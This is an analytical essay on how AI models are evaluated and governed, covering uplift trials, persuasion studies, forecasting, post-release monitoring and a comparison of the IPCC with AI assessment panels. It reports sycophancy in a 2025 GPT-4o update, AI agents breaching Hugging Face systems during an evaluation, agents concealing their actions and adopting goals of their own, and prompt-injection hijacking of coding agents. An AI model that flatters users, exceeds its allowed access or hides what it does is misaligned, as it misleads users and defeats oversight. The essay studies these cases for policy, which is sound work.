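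Over the same summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested models of that generation in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received no protocol and no instructions on which materials to use. Half, chosen at random, could consult models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off, and the other half had only the internet.

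Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). But 68.8% of the model group succeeded in keeping human cells alive, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The model group also got further through almost every stage of every task. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterwards and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

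With only nine successes, the trial could have detected only a very large difference in the main result. It is poor evidence that the models gave no help, but fairly good evidence that they didn't give novices anything like a fourfold advantage in laboratory work. The two studies set different tasks, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 doesn't measure how much of the benefit seen in on-screen tests is lost in the laboratory. It does suggest that officials who had seen only the 4.16 figure would have expected too much.

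The participants' chat records help explain this. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for cloning DNA they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a novice had no way to spot. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with access to models came to think the models less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that a model would have made the difference. Asking people how useful they expect a model to be is evidently a bad substitute for a trial.

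These results are about novices, and a trained biologist might gain more. The models tested are more than a year old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences.

The main weakness of uplift studies for judging a model before release is that they take too long. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, whereas outside testers had days with GPT-6 Astra. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends using such studies to learn how uplift works and how different people interact with a model, and perhaps to derive faster benchmarks from large trials.

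A permanent body seems well suited to studying how well early tests predict consequences. It could run laboratory trials continuously, find out which quick tests best predict their results, and use those tests on unreleased models. It would need to recheck the quick tests regularly, because a test that predicted laboratory success for one generation of models may not do so for the next.

The panel would also need trials it could compare. The results "no significant uplift", 2.53 times and 4.16 times come from trials with different tasks, participants and ways of counting. On 24 November 2026, the US centre released draft guidance for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, NIST's current term for advanced AI. The comment period runs until 22 February, so evaluators don't yet have a settled American method.

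### Persuasion in the laboratory and outside it

Researchers have studied AI persuasion both in experiments and in ordinary life. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models beat world championship debaters even when the debaters chose their topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

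The donations suggest that the effect extends to what people do, not only what they tell a researcher. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. From these results alone, an official might expect that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could sway an electorate.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the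 single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. The difference between the survey and field results is large enough to be convincing, and it is unlikely to be explained by the effect fading over time. In an earlier British experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. At that rate, a 21-point effect would still be about 8 points a month later. But the field experiment covered only one policy, and even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if a chatbot used by most voters pushed them all the same way.

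Outside the laboratory, the obstacle to AI persuasion seems to be getting people's attention. Simon (2026) argues this in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, citing an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. The saving is too small to transform politics.

Some evidence from the American midterm elections of November 2026 fits this. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, and Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect elections and seeing an advertisement differs from having a conversation.

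In one campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot, only 1.7% of them replied. At most a fifth of those who replied, or about 3 in every 1,000 voters contacted, kept talking for an hour or more. If each of them had moved by 21 points, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been less than a tenth of a point.

None of this covers people who go to a chatbot for advice and so are already paying attention to it. To predict political effects, a body should probably focus less on how well a model argues and more on how many people ask it what to think about politics.

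Society can also respond to a new capability in ways that reverse the expected effect. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists at reading scans within about five years. Hinton now says about a hundred systems for interpreting scans have federal approval, but demand for radiologists did not collapse. He gives two reasons in an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Hospitals did more scans because scans became cheaper, and he had based his idea of a radiologist on one former student who only interpreted scans and "never talked to people".

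A health economist might have pointed out the first mistake, and a hospital manager could have quickly corrected the second, without knowing how a neural network works. Predicting the last link takes people who know the job, the market or the electorate, so a panel of only AI specialists would tend to repeat Hinton's error.

### The flattering update of April 2025

Tests can also reassure people about a model that turns out badly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them, agreed with nearly everything and encouraged bad decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

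OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that May. The update had done well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought the model's manner slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, and its managers trusted the favourable results over the testers' impressions. One likely cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

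Repeating OpenAI's evaluations would have revealed nothing about flattery, because none of them measured it. The trial with real users was misleading because it counted approval, which flattery increases. Some harms also develop over weeks of conversation, and people rating one answer at a time won't notice them.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early and add tests for flattery. When it released GPT-5 that August, the system card included a flattery score and measurements from live use. These changes were sensible, but a flattery test mainly protects against a repeat of the same problem. Being willing to delay a launch when experienced testers feel uneasy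 is more likely to catch an unexpected one.

### How forecasters have done

Tests describe only the model being tested, so a body that wants to prepare governments also has to forecast. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took between six and 18.

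| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
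| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | None so far |

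The mathematics forecast was wrong by nearly three decades. Todd's forecast was not much better, giving the predicted achievement a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

Todd also blames the habit of extrapolating test scores in a straight line. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so forecasters who see a gain of two points and expect two more will guess far too low.

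Forecasters did better over a shorter period. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on most of the other tests, so predictions a year ahead can be good. However, they were 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking, the ability that governments most needed to know about.

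Todd's exercise covers only one period of unusually fast progress, and a forecaster who simply raised every estimate in response would do badly if progress slowed. Company leaders also have an interest in promising a lot, so they may have done well partly by luck.

In the table, forecasters expected models to improve far more slowly than they did, but were broadly right that the wider economy would look much the same. Hinton expected AI to affect radiologists' jobs sooner than it has, and the persuasion experiments suggested more political influence than anyone has found. A body that used one set of experts and one level of confidence for every step from capabilities to social effects would probably underestimate capabilities and overestimate how quickly they change society. It would do better to forecast each step separately.

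### What evaluators doubt, and what early tests can still do

Some of the strongest doubts about tests come from people who work on them. Alex Mallen of the research non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure that results mean much outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, called the situation "a mess" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. She thinks the problem is getting worse, because nobody has worked out how to evaluate even simple systems well, and each step from a model to an agent to a group of agents adds more sources of variation.

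Early tests predict consequences even less well when they are rushed. SecureBio had four business days to assess GPT-6 Astra, so it narrowed its assessment. According to a voluntary standard in the field, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

The same people still think testing has some value. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, counts test results among the best evidence about safety. Mallen believes these results are fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they aren't doing it to pursue some long-term goal.

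A more general reply is that an early test may only need to show which dangers deserve attention first, or that a precaution is due, rather than predict how many people a model will hurt. A test that exaggerates two models' abilities by about the same amount will still rank them correctly. And if a worrying score leads only to a slower release or a proper uplift study, a false alarm does little harm compared with missing a real danger in a model that nobody can withdraw.

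This reply works well for comparing similar models on one danger, but less well for comparing different dangers, because the distance between test and reality varies so much. In persuasion, the open conversation moved opinion 21 times as much as covert argument in everyday use. In hacking, there is almost no distance between test and reality, because both the test and the crime take place on a computer and an agent can carry out an attack with nobody guiding it, as the UK institute discovered in July. A moderately alarming result for hacking may therefore deserve a faster response than a spectacular one for persuasion, even though a simple ranking of scores would put persuasion first.

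Tests also work poorly as triggers if every new model sets them off, because people soon stop responding. To set a sensible threshold, someone has to know how often real harm followed past alarms, and they can only learn that by tracking models after release.

### Watching models after release

Monitoring real use can catch failures that are too rare to appear in small tests. A failure that happens once in a million uses has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 trials, but with 100 million uses a day, it happens about 100 times daily. Monitoring also covers requests, habits and combinations of tools that testers didn't think of.

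Someone still has to notice failures after release, and the developer holds the conversations in which they occur. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In the first report, OpenAI rated none of five operations above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such campaigns spread, according to Tadepalli. Several had so few readers that they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. No test before release could have measured the operations' reach, because it depended on how the public reacted. But OpenAI chose what to look for and what to publish, and its report could not include operations it failed to detect.

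Governments are still working out who should collect this sort of evidence. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. The resulting report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as areas for future work. It also calls for clearer responsibilities among the companies that build models, those that deploy them and the people who use them. A hospital may see a harmful answer without knowing that ten other hospitals have seen it too, and the developer may see all the answers without knowing that any patient was harmed.

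Monitoring works best for harms that somebody can recognise and report, such as a break-in. Slow changes in opinion, skill or employment produce no incident, and a count of complaints can't separate the model's effect from other causes. To measure such changes, researchers need a comparison group. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla created one by assigning chatbots at random, and a developer could do something similar by giving a new feature to a random selection of users a few months before the rest. Models that people download and run themselves are even harder to monitor, since no company sees how anyone uses them.

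Monitoring would also give a standing joint body the outcomes it needs to check its predictions from one model to the next. The body would learn most by making a separate prediction for each link between test results and consequences. For example, it might predict that a model will double novices' scores on a virology test, raise their success in the laboratory by less than half, and lead to no known attempt at misuse within a year. If one of these predictions failed, the body would know whether to fix the test, the uplift study or its assumptions about how people behave. The developer would have to supply usage data, but outside researchers should score the predictions.

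## How experts and governments agree on a report

Evidence about AI comes from test scores, laboratory trials, usage data and incident reports, which vary widely in quality. Someone has to assess this evidence as a whole before a government can use it. The IPCC has done this for climate science since 1988, and governments must approve the summary of each of its reports. In the two international assessments of AI, the *International AI Safety Report* and the reports of the UN Panel, experts decide the final text. Who has final approval affects how quickly a report comes out, how blunt it is and how easily a government can dismiss it.

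### How the IPCC gets governments to agree

The IPCC does no research of its own. In each cycle it reviews published work in three main reports, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to cut emissions, and then draws them together in a synthesis. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* and the organisation's fact sheets describe the main stages:

1. Governments agree an outline, which settles the questions a report will cover.
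2. Governments and other organisations nominate authors. The IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists elected by governments, chooses among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines.
3. The authors write two drafts for outside review. They answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the answers.
4. The authors prepare a final draft and a short Summary for Policymakers, and governments send written comments on the summary.
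5. Governments meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. They then accept the full report without debating its wording.

Politics affects a report from the first stage, when governments agree its outline. At a 2025 session in Hangzhou, they agreed the outlines of the three main reports in the IPCC's current cycle, despite what observers called entrenched positions. Some small delegations had already gone home, so the others took the final decisions without them, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*.

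The experts writing a report meet repeatedly and argue until they agree, as Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. They don't vote on the science. Where they can't agree, they describe the competing interpretations or express their uncertainty in words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%, so readers can tell a firm finding from a tentative one.

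Every government present has to agree to every line of the summary, rather than voting on it. But Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?* points out that the authors are in the room and can veto text they consider inaccurate. Acceptance of the full report is a looser endorsement, which the IPCC (2024) defines as agreement that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view.

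The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) works in much the same way. Its governments approve a summary line by line but only accept the chapters. According to IPBES, governments can send written comments between eight and two weeks before the meeting, which the experts use to prepare for the debate but not to revise the draft. Oweke notes that the IPBES cycle takes about three years, against six to seven at the IPCC. A process with line-by-line approval can therefore be twice as fast as the IPCC's, though three years would still be far too long for most questions about AI.

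### Two faster procedures for AI

Governments at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* but gave themselves no veto over it. For the February 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one representative to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed under an independent chair, Yoshua Bengio. Government nominees could object to a sentence, but Bengio and colleagues state that the experts had full discretion over the content.

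Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Reviewing the report lets a company correct mistakes about its own model without controlling the conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, provide the secretariat.

Britain's science department, DSIT, published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris. Planning for the next edition began that February, and the edition took about a year to produce. The team also publishes shorter Key Updates between editions, such as the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* in November 2025.

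The writers can work quickly partly because they accept sources that haven't been peer reviewed. According to Bommasani, they judge a source by its originality, its influence and how openly it describes its methods and limitations. Using unreviewed work seems unavoidable in a field where important results often appear first in a company's own documents, but it makes the writers' judgement matter more.

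The *International AI Safety Report* can record what experts already agree on, but it doesn't bring together those who disagree to try to resolve their differences. Bommasani would keep it that way, because writing the report already takes more than 100 people many months. A minister can cite the report as the best available summary, but an opponent can reply that it represents the judgement of one group of writers. That objection would be harder to make if both their governments had approved the text.

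Governments appoint the UN Panel's experts but have no part in the text of its report. The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July. In between, they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the panel on matters of content. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. The IPCC would have held that consultation before publication.

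The UN Panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*). Between annual reports, the Panel can issue thematic briefs.

| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the outline | Governments | The chair and writers, within the summit's mandate | The panel, within the General Assembly's mandate |
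| Who writes | Hundreds of authors, chosen from nominations | An independent chair and more than 100 experts | 40 appointed members |
| Outside comment before publication | Two reviewed drafts, then government comments on the summary | Governments' nominees and outside reviewers, including developers | Limited for the preliminary report, with wider consultation to follow |
| Who has the last word | Governments and authors together, on the summary | The experts | The members |
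| Time to produce the latest full report | Seven years and five months, for the sixth cycle | About a year | About four months, for the preliminary report |
| Faster products | Special reports | Key Updates | Thematic briefs |

### What the UN Panel concluded in July

The preliminary report is just under 60 pages long and ranges much more widely than the *International AI Safety Report*. Its seven subjects are:

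- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and farming;
- the economy;
- security and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and the safety of children;
- management, governance and reliability.

The panel leaves out military AI, as its mandate requires. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep up with what AI systems can do.

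The panel concluded that AI's benefits are real but depend on how people design and use it. One of its examples is an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on math practice problems than students without AI, and students with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127% better. When the researchers later assessed what the students had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. An education ministry that measured only the practice results would have missed this problem, which the tutoring version largely avoided.

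The panel found that access to AI is uneven in ways that can be dangerous. Developers train and test their models well in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides.

The panel believes AI agents require a different kind of oversight from chatbots because they can cause harm without anyone approving each step. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the documents or code it reads. The panel reports that this worked against popular coding agents in as many as 84% of attempts. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' codes of ethics, and found that hardly anyone measures whether they work.

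Some of the most useful pages list the questions the panel could not answer. It doesn't know whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive. It also doesn't know how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, although studies show that the expertise needed is falling. A government deciding which research to fund could start from this list. The list also suggests that the members were willing to leave a question open when they had only four months to answer it.

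### Dissent, developers' evidence and a disputed definition

The panel's members affirm "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). Tucker and colleagues think this statement plays down differences that the panel has a mandate to document. They would expect 40 experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and they consider such disagreement part of the panel's value. They want the panel to present competing positions with the reasons for each, and to grade its confidence consistently.

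One reply is that members could record a dissent and, as Bengio told governments in June, nobody had needed to. The report also contains plenty of conflicting evidence. Employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. Economic forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply.

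These are disagreements between studies, but the critics were asking about disagreements between members. A government can't learn from the report whether the panel's social scientists share its computer scientists' worries about losing control of AI. The lack of recorded dissent is only mildly reassuring, because a member with doubts may accept vaguer wording rather than object publicly. The critics seem right, and a confidence scale like the IPCC's would be a fairly easy remedy.

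The report's account of AI and hacking is the easiest place to judge Tucker and colleagues' complaint about evidence from developers. It describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. The account relies mainly on Anthropic's own publications. The UK institute had published its own tests of the same model in April, but the account doesn't mention them.

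The passage does draw on evidence from Mozilla, which used the model to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. This is better evidence than the developer's own claims, because a company repairing its own product has less reason to exaggerate. The panel will still need some data from developers, but it could label each claim about a model's abilities with who made the measurement, and look for a user or an outside tester who has checked it.

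Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the report's opening definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He compares this with earlier definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design to be more or less autonomous. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's 2024 AI Act restored the mention of design, but the panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives. Salvaggio thinks this makes AI seem to act by itself and draws attention away from the companies that build it.

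The rest of the report is less open to this charge. The panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, in a line that Salvaggio quotes with approval. It describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable" and points out that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and releases. The criticism therefore goes too far when applied to the whole report. It is more convincing about the definition, because lawmakers copy definitions from one text to another, usually without the surrounding text. The panel could address it by adding to the definition that people design these systems and set their objectives.

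### The first brief and the pace of releases

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had disclosed the incident in July, so the brief came seven to twelve weeks later, which is very quick for an international scientific body. The panel had been planning briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment, but was able to cover this unexpected event first.

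The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. The immediate lesson was that someone had overlooked basic security practices. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It also reviewed safeguards that AI companies could adapt from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

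The brief handles uncertainty better than the July report. It separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence of safety. In New York that day, Bengio also distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree (The Straits Times). The press release was less careful, announcing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" on the same day that several members were asking people to tone down their language about AI.

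The panel produced the brief quickly but released it as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke observes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel also cannot demand a company's records, so a brief on an incident is likely to rely heavily on what the companies involved choose to disclose. A quick brief is probably better at explaining why an event matters than at establishing exactly what happened.

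Developers still moved faster. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while the brief was being prepared or awaiting publication, and the two companies released three more models the day after it appeared. On 18 November Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. At that rate Google alone would release about 30 models a year and more than 200 during an IPCC cycle as long as the last one.

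An assessment doesn't need to cover every one of these models, since many are variants of one another. How quickly findings go out of date matters more, and that varies by subject. The top score on the mathematics test FrontierMath was 88% in the July report and 94% by September. The finding that chatbots serve most languages badly will probably last for years, and evidence on employment accumulates slowly however many models come out. An annual report suits these slower subjects. Hacking and the behaviour of agents need something closer to the brief, though even a brief can't help a government decide whether to worry about a model due the following week.

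### Should governments approve the text?

The argument for line-by-line approval is that it commits governments, as well as scientists, to the findings. A delegation that has agreed to a sentence in March can't easily dispute it at the climate talks in November. Governments take IPCC reports seriously because hundreds of experts write them and every member state approves them, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). The reports helped bring about the Paris Agreement's goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C, and international courts have cited them in rulings.

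The IPCC also argues that approval improves the writing. The people who approve the summary will have to use it, so they can tell the authors when a sentence is ambiguous. This would be useful for AI, where "the model resists shutdown" could mean anything from a contrived laboratory result to a company losing control of its servers.

Studies of the process suggest that delegates negotiate as well as edit. The scholarly chapter *Governmental Approval* draws on direct observation of IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022 and on participants' accounts. It traces governments' sense of ownership to the whole process, not only the final meeting, and describes approval as turning scientific facts into diplomatic ones. Some disputes are about interpreting the science, but when a sentence touches on relations between states or on the climate negotiations, delegates bargain over it as they would over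 a treaty.

At the approval session of March 2023, which overran by two days, governments bargained over the report's wording. Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Saudi Arabia resisted. Norway diluted the language on cutting emissions. Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting* reports that China tried to remove the statement that carbon pollution must fall by two-thirds in 12 years to keep warming to 1.5°C, but didn't object to the same figures appearing in a chart.

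China's position on the chart shows how governments can influence a report. Because authors can veto an inaccurate sentence, a government is unlikely to succeed in inserting a false one, but it can try to make a true sentence vaguer or move it where fewer people will look. Approval therefore softens a report mainly through emphasis and omission. The full chapters remain available, which protects researchers but helps less with ministers and journalists, who mostly read the summary.

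Governments sometimes reject a text entirely. For the IPCC's first assessment in 1990, its chair, Bert Bolin, prepared a synthesis of the three main reports. Governments would not approve it, and according to *Politics of Approval*, the meeting reached agreement only by combining long extracts from existing summaries.

Line-by-line approval accounts for little of the length of the IPCC's cycles. The first cycle took 21 months from the opening meeting to the synthesis report, and the sixth took seven years and five months, according to the table in Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The session that approved the sixth synthesis report lasted one week, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Even with a similar session for each of the three main reports, approval would have taken only a few weeks. The rest of the time went on planning, drafting, review and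 several extra reports, and the pandemic added further delay.

Governments have caused far more delay through their control of the timetable. In the first cycle they took seven months to agree when the reports should appear. In the current one, which began in July 2023, they still haven't agreed. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that a session in Addis Ababa in October 2026 ended without agreement, the sixth such failure since 2024. Many countries want all three main reports before governments review their progress under the Paris Agreement in November 2028. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several others want two of the three in 2029.

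Some of the reasons for delay are good. Scientists in poorer countries do their IPCC work unpaid, alongside regular jobs, and struggle to publish research in time for the authors to include it. Joyce Kimutai, a climate scientist who represents Kenya, argues that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction as well as legitimate concern about inclusion. Any government can block a date without having to prove which of these is its reason.

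According to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*, nearly 120 of the current cycle's 664 authors responded with an open letter. They promised to keep working and warned that an assessment can't serve its purpose if it appears after the decisions it was meant to inform.

An AI panel that adopted government approval would have the same problems, and they would probably be worse. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so those countries' delegates would be negotiating sentences about companies whose success matters to both countries. The September press release's line about safeguards unravelling would be very unlikely to get through such a meeting. The United States also voted against the UN Panel's membership and might stay away. The other governments could then approve a summary, but it would lack the United States' endorsement,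 which would count most.

Leaving governments out also makes a report easier for them to disown. The UN Panel can publish whatever its members agree on, but any government can respond that it never accepted the text. The *International AI Safety Report* offers a modest compromise, in which governments' nominees see how the argument develops and can contest it, but can't delay the report. This is unlikely to create the sense of ownership that a week of line-by-line negotiation does, but it may give each government at least one official who understands why the text reads as it does.

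An AI panel would probably do better to let experts publish their assessments and briefs on their own authority, and to ask governments once a year to approve a page or two of findings that change slowly. It would have to set the date in advance and release the experts' report whether or not governments had finished. A government could still dispute the wording of the findings it was asked to approve, but it could no longer delay the experts' report.

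## How findings lead to decisions

Testers can find that a model is dangerous, and experts can agree on a report about it, without changing what anyone does. Someone with authority has to act on the finding. Institutions differ in who has that authority and in what happens if it isn't used. The table lists four routes from a finding to an action, with the strongest at the top.

| Route | Example | Who must act | What happens if they don't |
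|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | American review of genetic engineering experiments from the 1970s | The researcher, who needs approval before starting | The experiment can't begin, and an institution that goes ahead risks losing federal money |
| Legal alert | The EU's scientific panel on AI | The EU's AI Office, which has two weeks to decide | The model stays on the market |
| Political forum | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Any government that chooses to | Governments can raise the matter again at the next meeting |
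| Company promise | The White House accord of September 2026 | The company, under its own board | The accord contains no penalty |

The main difference is that work under prior review waits until somebody approves it, while on the other three routes a model stays in use until somebody intervenes. Doubt and delay there benefit the developer.

### Prior review of genetic engineering

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of recombinant DNA work, which joins DNA from different organisms. They also asked the National Institutes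 of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (the *RAC*) that October.

In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and physicians, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the danger, and that a few should wait. The RAC held its first meeting straight afterwards. In 1976 NIH turned the Asilomar principle into guidelines that set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work, and prohibited some experiments, such as copying the gene for botulinum toxin.

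Once the system had settled down, a review went roughly like this:

1. The researcher used the guidelines to work out how much containment an experiment needed.
2. A biosafety committee at the researcher's own institution checked the plan.
3. If the experiment was of a new or especially dangerous kind, the RAC discussed it, usually in public.
4. The RAC made a recommendation, and NIH's director took the decision.

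The RAC began with about a dozen members, nearly all of them scientists. Critics objected that biologists were policing themselves. In 1978 the government enlarged the committee to 25 and set aside about a third of the seats for people from fields such as law, ethics and public health.

Formally, the committee could only advise. Its power came from NIH, which made following the guidelines a condition of its grants. An institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to apply the guidelines to all such work on its premises, whoever paid for it. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles lost NIH funding because he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without permission.

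Companies that took no NIH money had no legal duty to follow its guidelines. Congress considered several bills to cover them in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. The leading biotechnology companies followed the guidelines anyway, and from 1980 NIH let them submit their plans under a voluntary scheme that protected trade secrets. Eli Lilly, for example, asked for permission to grow insulin-producing bacteria in volumes above the guidelines' 10-litre limit. Companies had practical reasons to cooperate, since Congress could still pass a law, an accident during work that broke the guidelines would have been hard to defend in court, and some towns, including Cambridge in Massachusetts, had made the guidelines local law.

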